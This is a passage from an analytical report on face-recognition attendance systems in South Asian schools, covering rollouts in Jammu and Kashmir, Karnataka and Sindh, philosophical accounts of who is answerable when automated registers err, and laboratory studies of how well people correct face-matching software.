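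Some doubt remains, partly because people use the names loosely. Bhargav (2025), in *919 staffers of education department found absent, served explanation notice*, calls the employees' face-recognition app the "JK Smart Attendance App". *Ensure Aadhaar-Based VSK Chatbot Attendance in All Govt/Private Schools* (Jammu Kashmir News Service, 2025) also quotes a September 2025 circular telling schools to use the chatbot or "Aadhaar-based attendance". Aadhaar is India's national identity number, so the phrase could mean a biometric check or just that the pupil's record includes the number. But Greater Kashmir reported that late in 2025 teachers were still asking for biometric attendance in higher secondary classes, which they would be unlikely to do if their pupils already had it.

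#### What the circular would do for a face-recognition register

A school with cameras could copy the procedure. A paper list made by a teacher who had looked at the children would reveal a swap like the one between Meera and Divya, but making it would take up the time the camera was supposed to save. The list would not expose a teacher who invents a pupil, because the same teacher makes both records and can add the pupil to each. Catching that requires someone from outside the classroom to visit and check.

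The penalties could also make comparisons between the manual and digital registers less reliable. The department treats "significant discrepancies between manual and digital records" as serious lapses that may lead to disciplinary action, along with deliberate manipulation, proxy marking and unauthorised uploads. But a discrepancy may only mean that the teacher correctly recorded attendance that the face-recognition software got wrong. A teacher who fears discipline has a good reason to copy one register from the other.

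#### Informal supervisors of the staff app

In a circular, the Directorate of School Education Jammu (2024) complained that senior officers and heads were not monitoring the employees' app properly, and repeated an allegation that ordinary teachers were handling its portals at district and zonal level. It ordered the chief education officers to have the portals handed to the most senior official, to certify within two days that no teacher was still handling them, and to send in the name, job title and mobile number of the person now in charge at each office.

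This is the closest any of these authorities comes to naming a supervisor. But the circular does not mention training or address why teachers had been doing the work. If the senior officials were too busy for it before, they may give it back to the same teachers, this time without telling anyone.

In July 2025 the territory's chief secretary directed that teachers' salaries be linked to their attendance. Bhargav reports that in November a district team in Rajouri made a surprise check of the app and found 919 employees recorded as absent, and that the district's administrator had the education department ask all of them for an explanation. Asking first is fairer than immediately cutting pay, but it leaves employees to prove that they were at work. Bhargav does not say how many were on leave, had forgotten to use the app, or had tried to use it and failed.

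### Karnataka: a launch without a rule for the unrecognised child

In June 2025 Karnataka appeared to drop its plan to use face recognition in schools. Within days of the education minister telling the state assembly that schools would use it, the department denied that it had any such proposal under consideration, according to Shivani (2025), in *Karnataka scraps facial recognition plan for govt school attendance*. The plan would have covered 5.2 million pupils in 52,686 schools. Privacy International's *Classrooms to be fitted with AI face-recognition to track student attendance* gives a figure of 525,000 pupils, but that would average only ten per school, so the higher number is much more plausible.

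A year later Karnataka launched the system after all, as part of its Nirantara programme. Sundararajan (2026), in *Karnataka launches 'Nirantara' AI-based facial recognition attendance system for schools, PU colleges*, reports that digital attendance will be compulsory in government and government-aided schools and pre-university colleges from the 2026–27 school year. The system uses a phone app that can record many pupils at once. The state first tried it in Gadag district and reported positive results, but apparently no error rate. In November 2026 Privacy International was still calling the system "planned", so it is unclear how many schools are using it.

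A government order makes the Centre for e-Governance, a state technology body, responsible for implementing the system. The state has also told officials to make sure that the app works in poor light and identifies pupils accurately, but Sundararajan mentions nobody in the school who is assigned to check the register or allowed to change it.

The budget may leave little money for such a person. Sundararajan puts the cost at 21.6 million rupees, or about 410 rupees a school, which might pay for software but not for phones or staff. The Kannada-language newspaper Udayavani (2026) gives a figure a hundred times as high, so one of the two probably has a misplaced decimal point.

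Udayavani also reports that the app will identify pupils' faces three times a day to stop fraud in the school meals programme. The UK's security authority considers it typical for biometric systems to fail to recognise 1 to 5 per cent of users. At that rate, an average school of 99 pupils would have about 3 to 15 failures to sort out each day. A school with more than 800 pupils, like one mentioned by a North Karnataka teacher whom Shivani quotes, would have 24 to 120. The real numbers could easily be higher, because the British range comes from guidance on doors to secure buildings, where people stand still in front of a sensor.

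The reports on Nirantara give no rule for these children. In 2025, when the plan first came up, a parent in Sindhanur asked whether a child would be marked absent and miss out on benefits if the app failed to scan the child's face properly. Commercial products usually have a way to handle this. On the forum of Teachmint, an Indian classroom technology company, Yash (2026) asked much the same question in *How can teachers mark attendance for unrecognized students?* The reply was that the teacher can mark the pupil by hand and update the photograph.

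Karnataka's app may have a similar button, but pressing it would carry some risk for a teacher. Madhyamam reported in June 2026 that the state would take action against teachers who gave false figures. A teacher who marks Meera present by hand might have to defend the entry months later. Leaving her absent is safer for the teacher, because the state is looking for invented pupils rather than pupils wrongly marked absent, but Meera could lose her lunch.

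Telangana's order on exam eligibility for student teachers, which applies from 2026–27, has a similar gap. According to Deccan Chronicle, the school education department told the state's director of examinations to proceed immediately, in consultation with the educational research council. The order therefore names the official who will use the data, but the newspaper's report mentions nobody who will correct errors in it. A student with a wrong record would need to find that person before the fee deadline.

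### Sindh: the support system on its first day

Sindh's Facial Recognition Attendance Monitoring and Evaluation System, or FRAMES, checks the attendance of employees rather than pupils. Staff scan their faces with a phone app when they arrive at school and when they leave. Of the three schemes, it had the most detailed support arrangements before the launch.

On 4 August 2026 the province's chief minister, Murad Ali Shah, approved a pilot in six districts. He told the education secretary, Zahid Abbasi, to set up "a robust support and monitoring mechanism" and make sure schools got all the technical help they needed, according to The News' *CM approves facial recognition attendance system for schools from Aug 17* (2026). The education minister said at the same meeting that all staff in the six districts were already registered, testing was complete and the department was fully prepared.

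The day before the launch, the department gave more details, reported in The Express Tribune's *Sindh schools put teachers under facial-recognition watch* (2026). The department said it had trained administrators, heads and teachers, with special training for heads so that they could help their staff, and had a mechanism for identifying and resolving technical problems. Staff who were not yet registered could contact the office of the Director General for Monitoring and Evaluation, which suggests that registration was less complete than the minister had said. Teachers without a smartphone could use the head's phone or a colleague's, which in practice would make whoever owned the phone responsible for helping them.

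On 17 August, teachers at Idara Sharqia Government Girls Secondary School in Karachi opened the app and got error messages reading "Server is busy, please wait a few seconds and try again" or "School not assigned to user". Several teachers tried repeatedly without success. Attempts to reach the authorities went unanswered, and the teachers signed the paper register instead, according to The Express Tribune's *Technical glitches mar digital attendance rollout* (2026).

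Neither message concerns face recognition. "School not assigned to user" most likely means that the database did not link the teacher to the school. A head trained to guide staff through the app can't fix that. Only someone with access to the registration records can, and calls to that person's office presumably went unanswered. The "server is busy" message is odder, because the app is supposed to work without an internet connection and upload its records later. The department may have designed the offline mode for schools with no signal, but not for days when its own server was overloaded.

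The education secretary, the monitoring office and the trained head were the designated supervisors, but that morning the teachers recorded their own attendance in the paper register that FRAMES was meant to replace. The Express Tribune doesn't report whether anyone would later copy those entries into FRAMES, or who would do it. If nobody did, the teachers would appear absent on the pilot's first day, and their only evidence of attendance would be entries they had written themselves.

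One school's experience is limited evidence about a pilot that covers 49,565 employees. The Express Tribune reports that some other Karachi schools also went back to paper, but not how many. Such systems often have trouble on the first day, and it can pass. *DoSE NOTOFIES ON SMILE APP IMPLEMENTATION*, from Nagaland's information department, DIPR Nagaland, describes an app for school staff in that north-eastern Indian state that also combines face recognition with a location check. Heavy traffic caused problems there too, and most were fixed by the app's second year, according to the department. Sindh planned to assess its pilot before expanding it, but does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

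### The case for taking the register away from people

The authorities behind these schemes are responding to real problems. Teachers at the Karachi school welcomed FRAMES even on the morning it failed them, because they thought it could expose colleagues who draw a salary without regularly coming to work. Honest teachers stand to gain from a record of arrival times that no colleague or head can quietly change, and the pupils of absent teachers stand to gain more. Shah argued for the system on the grounds that children can't get a good education unless their teachers are there.

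Pupils' registers can also be false. In Jammu and Kashmir, some older pupils enrol at a school but study at a private coaching centre, a practice called "dummy admission". According to Greater Kashmir, these pupils rarely attend class but help to raise their schools' pass rates, and the practice has gone unchecked for years. The schools have little reason to report them. The teachers who asked for biometric attendance in late 2025 wanted to end dummy admissions.

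An Indian lawyer, N. K. Goswami, asked the Supreme Court to make biometric attendance compulsory nationwide for the same reason. Careers360's *SC refuses to entertain PIL for mandatory biometric attendance system in schools* (2026) reports that the court declined to hear the case in August 2026 and told Goswami to try a high court. The court did not rule on whether the idea was good.

In Karnataka, the concern is that food meant for school meals will be taken. If the number of meals a school receives depends on its register, someone can add ten false names and take ten meals' worth of supplies. Face recognition makes this much harder, because they would have to find ten extra faces three times a day.

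A machine record therefore takes discretion away from people who use it well as well as from those who might abuse it. The teacher from North Karnataka visits the homes of absent pupils and excuses the absence if there is a genuine reason. A strict face-scan system might not allow this. None of the three governments has published a comparison of false entries before and after the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Face recognition also would not stop a teacher from scanning in at 8.15 and then sitting in the staff room all day.

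### Correcting a machine that is supposed to check you

Somebody has to be able to add the pupils the system misses, and the teacher is the obvious person to do it. But the authorities bought the system because they did not fully trust teachers to report who was present.

Suppose that 36 of the 40 children in a class come to school, and the app recognises 34 of them. An honest teacher adds the other two by hand, while a dishonest one also adds the four who stayed at home. The register then contains six manual entries instead of two, but nothing else in the data distinguishes a child the camera missed from one who was absent.

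If the state lets teachers add names freely, cheating is about as easy as it was on paper. If it forbids this, any child who is present but not recognised by the system is marked absent, and in Karnataka may also miss a meal. Threatening punishment is a middle course, but it discourages honest corrections as well as dishonest ones, because honest teachers can't prove afterwards that the children they added were there.

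Having the head decide instead of the teacher, as Jammu and Kashmir does with mismatches, helps only if their interests differ. With dummy admissions, the head may have more to gain from a false register than the teacher, since the pass rate is the school's. With FRAMES, heads help staff use a system meant to catch absent staff, and they may be reluctant to report a colleague they see every day.

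An outside inspector has fewer such ties, but one who visits once a quarter will catch only some kinds of fraud. If the inspector counts heads, the next surprise visit will expose a teacher who records pupils who are not there every day, but a teacher who does this on one day in ten, at random, has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding detection at each visit.

The number of manual entries can help inspectors decide which schools to visit. Six manual entries out of 40 is 15 per cent, well above the failure rate that a working system should have. The cause might be fraud, or it might be a dark classroom and old enrolment pictures, so the figure justifies a visit but not a punishment. Jammu and Kashmir already sends its inspectors first to schools with abnormal attendance figures, and could treat a high share of manual entries in the same way. An unusually low share would also justify a visit, in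 case teachers have become afraid to correct the app.

Critics of Karnataka's plan suggest that people closer to the school should do the checking. According to Privacy International, a coalition of 31 organisations asked the chief minister to cancel the plan, and activists argue that the state's existing School Development and Monitoring Committees can hold schools to account without tracking anyone's face. Local people may know whether a child was at school on a given day, which a district inspector would not, but they may also find it hard to accuse a teacher they see regularly.

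## Theory: what makes a supervisor answerable

Karnataka plans to act against teachers who give false attendance figures, though a phone app makes most of the entries. Whether it is fair to hold a teacher responsible for the app's entries depends on what the teacher could have known and done. Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection to the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation and some freedom to act. A school can't create these conditions just by naming a teacher in a policy document. Where supervisors lack them, some scholars would equip the supervisors better, while others would make the institution prove that it should be using the system at all.

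### Four conditions for a teacher at the gate

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if the supervisor has:

- causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do and when
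- self-control, meaning the ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning the wish to do the job properly

Suppose the terminal at the gate rejects Meera twice and she turns to the teacher on duty. The teacher has causal power over the register if he or she can mark Meera present and the entry stays. The teacher would have none in Rao's college design, where only an administrator can change an entry. A manual entry can also be what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a control that only seems to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. The teacher's correction would be one if the register accepted it but the lunch system kept using the failed scan.

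A pseudo-option differs from a real but unattractive option. A teacher who can add Meera by hand, but fears having to defend the entry months later, still has causal power, because the fear affects the teacher's intentions.

For epistemic access, the teacher only needs to know that the child is Meera, that a failed scan will count as an absence, that Meera may miss a meal as a result, and how to prevent this. The teacher doesn't need to understand templates or thresholds. A temporary teacher may not recognise Meera, and a regular teacher may not know that the scan failed if a ceiling camera takes attendance. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the AI Act covers understanding a system's output but does not mention its input. In a school, the input is often the problem, because the porch is dark or the enrolment picture is two years old.

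Self-control in this sense depends partly on working conditions. If a job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, the supervisor lacks self-control, however conscientious he or she is. Teachers notice when the system rejects a pupil, but nothing draws their attention to a false match, and people are bad at monotonous work like checking hundreds of accepted faces for one.

Even an honest supervisor's intentions can go wrong. For example, the gate teacher also has a lesson to start, which conflicts with supervising the system. Sterz and colleagues add that accountability can backfire, because supervisors who must file a report after every override may stop overriding.

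On this account, a supervisor who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. So a teacher who could easily have corrected Meera's entry, but left her marked absent because that was safer, is responsible but not effective. A teacher with no access to the register isn't responsible for the entry, but may still be responsible for failing to phone the office.

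The definition sets no minimum for any of the conditions. The paper presents this as a strength, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of control. But a head teacher can't use the definition to decide whether ten minutes a day is enough time to read the match log.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) later refined this account. Drawing on design workshops and research into what makes work motivating, it argues that a satisfying job makes fitting intentions more likely. For instance, attendance software could show the gate teacher how many wrong absences their corrections prevented that week.

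*Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Power and knowledge may therefore be hard to separate in practice. If a school doesn't let its supervisor override the system, the supervisor may also stop trying to understand it. But the finding is about how overseers see themselves, and a parent might judge them differently.

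### Control that reaches back to the designers

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a theory of what it would take for people to remain in control of weapons that choose their own targets. They extend it to civilian technology such as self-driving cars, and it covers everyone from the designer to the user. They argue that having a person present is not enough, because that person may only be pressing a button by reflex when a light comes on. Meaningful control requires two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

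#### Tracking

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. Its answer must change when those facts change, so getting the right answer isn't enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow. It did well on the pictures it was given, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

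A register that correctly shows Meera as present has to pass the same kind of test. The software would have to leave her marked absent if her sister came instead, and mark her present even in poor light. In the earlier invented example, no threshold does both, so the register can track the facts only if a person corrects it.

The theory does not specify whose reasons the system should respond to. A ministry that wants to catch invented pupils might prefer software that rejects every doubtful match, while Meera's parents want her marked present. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can have meaningful control of a system and use it for bad ends.

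#### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for its effects. In one military example, programmers know the weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

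A school could easily end up in the same position. The vendor's engineers know that old photographs cause failures but consider the register the school's concern. The head also sees it as the school's concern but believes the claims in the sales brochure.

People can also be responsible for an error because of an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is still responsible for having started to drink. Similarly, a head who bought a product without checking who could change its entries may be responsible for a mistake that the gate teacher was later unable to correct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that users must check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A vendor fails in that duty if it won't let a school try the override before the school signs a contract.

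### Many hands

Wrong entries often have several causes. Suppose the vendor supplied the terminal with a threshold of 0.70 and the education department ordered schools to close the register at 8.30. The head put the terminal in a dark porch, and the technician had not replaced last year's photograph. Meera scored 0.66, so the terminal marked her absent. The teacher, with 30 children waiting, did not correct the entry before 8.30.

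If any one of the five had acted differently, Meera would probably have been marked present. Each therefore contributed to the error, but each can truthfully say the error would not have happened without the other four. The vendor can add that a lower threshold would have accepted her sister's face as hers.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts her example, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. So many programmers and executives had worked on it that the responsibility of key individuals was hard to make out.

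Several people can share responsibility under the definition that Sterz and colleagues use, as long as each has the power, the knowledge and the self-control. The definition does not cover cases where these are split between people. If the teacher knows that Meera's scans keep failing, and only the technician can replace her photograph but does not know about the failures, neither is responsible for the old photograph, even though together they had everything needed to replace it. Sterz and colleagues leave out group responsibility for simplicity and say the definition could be adapted to include it. A school can deal with most of the problem more directly by requiring the teacher to report repeated failures and the technician to act on the reports.

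Contracts can worsen the problem of many hands. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an American law article, argues that contractual limits on liability, along with other features of negligence and product liability law, distance companies that make AI products from the harm those products cause. It proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. That might help someone injured by a machine, but it would probably do less for Meera, since few families would sue over a wrongly recorded absence or a missed lunch.

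### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, the blame may still fall on one of them. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

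One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open, and the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made mistakes, but their control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

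Safety certification can have the same effect. Under the American rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, if an attendance product allows manual entries, as greytHR's does, its vendor could argue that any wrong absence is the fault of whoever didn't record the attendance manually.

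According to Elish, moral crumple zones are most likely right after a highly publicised accident, when journalists need an explanation quickly. By contrast, the technicians who operated the Therac-25 largely escaped blame, because investigators had spent months on the case before it became public and because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned.

Few newspapers will report that a pupil was wrongly marked absent, so in schools the pressure would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from disciplinary rules such as Jammu and Kashmir's penalties for mismatched registers. The Therac-25 case suggests that teachers will get more blame for false non-matches, which they can see, than for false matches, which they usually can't.

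The evidence for the theory is a set of prominent accidents that Elish selected. They show that the nearest operator can be blamed, but not how often this happens.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that laws and guidelines on oversight help create such scapegoats. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. According to the appendix, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for meaningful human involvement.

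The argument starts from experiments and field studies in which people deferred to software when it was wrong or overruled it when it was right. If people can't supervise software as the policies require, the policies don't protect anyone. But they still reassure the public, which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system. When the system fails, the agency's leaders and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to be watching it.

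This allows an agency to promote an algorithm while deflecting responsibility for its use. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion". After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed the investigators. Green replies that the chief and the vendors had chosen to use the technology.

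#### Does the argument apply to a register?

Part of the case rests on an old paradox about automation. An agency buys software because it outperforms people, then asks those same people to check its work. The paradox is weaker in a classroom because Meera's class teacher can see whether she is in the room. Many of the algorithms Green discusses predict something nobody can yet observe, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime.

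So teachers may be good at correcting false non-matches in a class they know. Green's doubts are more convincing for false matches, temporary teachers and crowded lecture halls. They also apply to the usual remedy of telling staff about automation bias, since a warning does not relieve the time pressure on a teacher with 30 children waiting at the gate. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

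Green also objects that a capable supervisor makes a system look more acceptable, including to people who ought to reject it for other reasons. This objection would apply even if supervision were perfect. Green wants police face recognition banned altogether. A parent who thinks schools should not scan children's faces has a similar complaint, which a better override button would not address.

#### Putting the burden of proof on the institution

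Green would require public bodies to justify human oversight rather than simply remove it. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, a public body would have to explain in a written report why the algorithm is suitable and provide evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, ideally with laypeople first and then with the staff who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need similar approval from the city council before they use surveillance technology.

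Under such a rule, Karnataka would have had to publish how often the app failed in Gadag district, and what teachers did about the pupils it missed, before launching its system. Citing "positive results" from the district would not have been enough. Employees would remain accountable, but less so if the agency had no good reason to expect that they could do the job.

### The case for keeping a named person

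For Meera to get her lunch, someone at the school has to notice the mistake and change the entry before noon. A report approved in the state capital doesn't do that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue more generally that tracing ensures somebody is always able and motivated to prevent the harm, in addition to finding someone to blame afterwards.

Michigan tried doing without such a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a computer system that accused people of unemployment benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewed the case. The human reviewers were still wrong far too often, as Green would expect. The reviewed cases may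 also have differed from the others, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of review alone.

#### Nine jobs for a human

Crootof and colleagues agree with Green that lawmakers add humans carelessly. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they assume that putting a person next to a machine will combine the strengths of both. The authors' remedy is to decide what the person is for, and they list nine possible jobs. In a school, these might be:

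- correcting errors, such as Meera's false absence
- keeping things going in a breakdown, as the Karachi teachers did with their paper register
- explaining a decision to a parent
- treating a pupil with dignity, so that a child isn't dealing only with a screen
- taking the blame or the legal liability
- standing in as proof that someone has checked
- slowing the process down, for example before a message about an absence goes to parents
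- keeping a human job in existence
- helping pupils to use the terminal

These jobs need different powers. Correcting errors requires access to the register, and taking attendance when the system fails requires a spare paper list. Taking the blame requires no power, so a school that appoints a "supervisor" without defining the role may accidentally create a moral crumple zone.

The list also limits how far Green's evidence applies, because much of that evidence concerns people who try to correct a machine's judgement. Someone who is bad at spotting false matches may still be good at running a paper register when the server is down.

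#### Overseeing the overseer

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, keeps human supervisors but assumes that they will sometimes fail. The idea comes from democratic theory, in which citizens can trust a government partly because elections and courts provide a check if it doesn't deserve their trust. Laux proposes six principles for building similar distrust into oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, institutions with limited powers, accountability that includes review by courts, and transparency.

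Supervisors can fail because they lack competence or because they have the wrong incentives. Laux also separates people who influence a decision before it is made from those who can only correct it later. A teacher who confirms each name before the register closes is in the first group and needs to know the pupils. An office worker who reviews yesterday's entries is in the second and needs to spot patterns in the log, and perhaps to have no stake in the school's attendance figures.

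The principles can conflict. Changing the reviewer every term makes it harder for reviewers and teachers to cover for each other, but each new reviewer has to learn the job. Collective decisions reduce the influence of one dishonest person, as in a jury, but a small school may have nobody to spare for a second check. Jammu and Kashmir's certificates and surprise inspections already reflect a good deal of distrust of teachers. By Laux's reasoning, the heads who sign the certificates and the inspectors who visit need checking too.

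Laux largely supports Green's demand for proof, but has a reservation about fairness. Tests work well when people agree on what counts as a good result. They agree much less about what makes a decision fair, so a written justification can create a false impression of certainty. Attendance is one of the easier things to test, because a second person can call the roll and compare it with the register. An education department therefore has little excuse for not doing so.

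### What each theory predicts

None of these arguments shows how supervisors in schools actually behave. Each does imply something that a school or a researcher could check.

| View | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sterz and colleagues | Training gate staff does not reduce wrong entries if the staff have no way to get them changed | Errors fall after training alone |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Faults last longer when the people who know the system's limits do not answer for the register | Faults last just as long when one person does both |
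| Many hands | Complaints are less likely to lead to a correction when more organisations control the system | The number of organisations makes no difference |
| Elish | After a visible failure, schools blame the nearest member of staff, even one with little control | Schools usually trace the failure to settings, equipment or management |
| Green | Registers that staff have corrected are no more accurate than the software's own | Corrections make registers clearly more accurate |
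| Crootof and colleagues | Staff with a specific task correct more errors than staff told only to "oversee" | The description of the job makes no difference |
| Laux | An independent second checker reduces false entries by staff who gain from them | False entries are as common with the second checker |

The views conflict over a supervisor who has the title but cannot override the system. Elish's theory suggests that appointing such a supervisor shifts blame without reducing errors. A defender of named supervisors could reply that even a supervisor who cannot change an attendance entry can keep calling the office until it makes the correction.

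A researcher could test Elish's theory by randomly assigning schools to have no named supervisor, a named supervisor who can't change entries, or one who can. On unannounced days, an outsider would call the roll and count the wrong entries still in the register that evening. The researcher would also record whom the school blamed for each error. If the supervisors who couldn't change entries got more of the blame, and their registers were no more accurate than those of schools with no supervisor, the result would strongly support the theory. If their registers were nearly as accurate as those of supervisors who could change entries, then naming a supervisor would by itself reduce errors more than the theory predicts.

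## Experiments: how well people correct a face-recognition system

In laboratory experiments, people who check a face-recognition system's results by comparing photographs of strangers catch some of its errors, accept many others and sometimes overrule it when it is right. When the system is accurate, they usually do better than they would alone but worse than the system would alone. Green's doubts about human oversight therefore look justified for a clerk who compares pictures. The experiments did not test the much easier task of a class teacher who knows the pupils.

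### Choosing from a list of lookalikes

Some face-recognition systems show a person the most similar faces on file and let that person decide whether any of them match. Australia's passport office used one to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people worked with that system. Each participant saw a new passport photograph above eight others, which commercial software had picked from more than a million. Half of these sets of eight included an earlier picture of the applicant. The participant had to find it or decide that it wasn't there.

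Thirty-six students got 45 per cent of the lists right when the applicant was an adult and 39 per cent when the applicant was a child aged 6 to 13. The children were harder to match even though their earlier pictures were more recent, at about six years old on average compared with almost ten for the adults.

A second experiment gave people 18 seconds for each list. The 48 untrained participants scored 47.6 per cent. The 24 passport staff who reviewed such lists in their daily work scored 48.1 per cent, and seven specialist facial examiners scored 69.1 per cent. Accuracy did not rise with years in the job, and individual officers' scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

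The examiners had more training than the other staff, but they may also have had more talent. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports a score of 76 per cent on the same kind of test for seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. That was not significantly different from the examiners' score. White and colleagues recommend testing staff and choosing those who do well. A school could do this for less money than it would spend sending whichever staff are available on a course.

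A school would face this task if its software gave office staff a list of likely names for an unrecognised pupil. Scores would probably be higher than in 2015, because a roll of 1,000 contains fewer lookalikes than a national database, and an enrolment picture should be one year old rather than six. But siblings, who can look alike, often go to the same school.

### What the machine's answer does to a person's judgement

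An attendance system usually gives one answer instead of a list. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin tested how such an answer affects the person checking it in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020). They asked 376 volunteers to rate 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels carried no information.

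The labels still influenced the volunteers' decisions. Without a label, volunteers mistook 19 per cent of the pairs showing different people for the same person. This rose to 25 per cent when the label said "same person" and fell to 17 per cent when it said "different people". Although 18 per cent of volunteers distrusted human judgement and only 8 per cent distrusted computers, labels attributed to either source influenced them equally.

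Howard and colleagues wanted to know whether the labels had made people look less carefully. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from that person's readiness to give one answer rather than the other. If *H* is the share of same-person pairs that someone accepts, and *F* is the share of different-person pairs that he or she accepts, then:

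- sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve. A higher *d′* means the person is better at telling whether two faces are the same, and a higher *c* means the person needs to see more similarity before answering "same".

With the label "same person", *H* was 72 per cent and *F* was 25 per cent, which gives a *d′* of about 1.26 and a *c* of about 0.05. With "different people", they were 66 and 17 per cent, which gives a *d′* of about 1.37 and a *c* of about 0.27. Only the difference in *c* was statistically reliable. People could tell faces apart about equally well with either label, but the label changed how much similarity they required before judging two faces to be the same person. Telling a supervisor to look harder may therefore do little to reduce automation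 bias.

Random labels don't imitate a working product well, and a real system that is nearly always right might influence people more. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested labels that were right more often than wrong and found that the wrong ones reduced accuracy. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* that this happened even when participants were told to ignore the labels. After a round in which every label was correct, participants relied on the labels more and made more mistakes when wrong ones appeared. School staff might likewise miss more of a system's errors after a month in which it worked well.

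### Adding a person to an accurate system

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) studied people working with a more accurate system. The real software behind it had judged every pair of faces in the test correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing some of its answers, usually on the pairs with scores closest to the threshold. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the system's answer on the screen. The researchers told them to correct the system when they thought it was wrong.

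Two later experiments used the same approach. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), Carragher, Sturman and Hancock also asked participants how much they trusted the system. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), Hua, Hancock and Carragher removed the faces from the screen after two, five or ten seconds. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

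| Experiment | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, yes-or-no answer (53 people) | 75.5 | 83.5 | 97.6 |
| Carragher and Hancock, answer with a similarity score (48 people) | 76.2 | 86.6 | 97.6 |
| Carragher and Hancock, system wrong only on easy pairs (38 people) | 75.3 | 82.9 | 90.5 |
| Carragher and colleagues (160 people) | 82.2 | 91.3 | 95.0 |
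| Hua and colleagues (129 people) | 65.3 | 78.9 | 92.3 |

A participant who accepted every answer the system gave would have scored as well as the system. Most participants did worse because they overruled it when it was right and caught too few of its errors to make up for it. In the first experiment, the system's wrong answers made people less accurate than they had been without help, by about 5 percentage points on same-person pairs and 15 points on different-person pairs.

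In the third row, which is the most discouraging, the system erred only on pairs that about nine in ten people or more had judged correctly without help. Participants' accuracy on those pairs fell, and they were again less accurate overall than the system, although Carragher and Hancock had expected them to spot its mistakes and outperform it. People did not follow the system blindly, however, because their accuracy stayed about the same when they were given one that was right only 55 per cent of the time.

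Green predicts that registers corrected by staff will be no more accurate than those the software produces alone, and these averages fit that prediction. But the tests use difficult pairs of photographs, on which the real software made few or no mistakes. In a dark school porch, the software may fail to recognise a child whom any teacher would know, and human corrections would then help more than they did in the tests.

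#### Trust and accuracy

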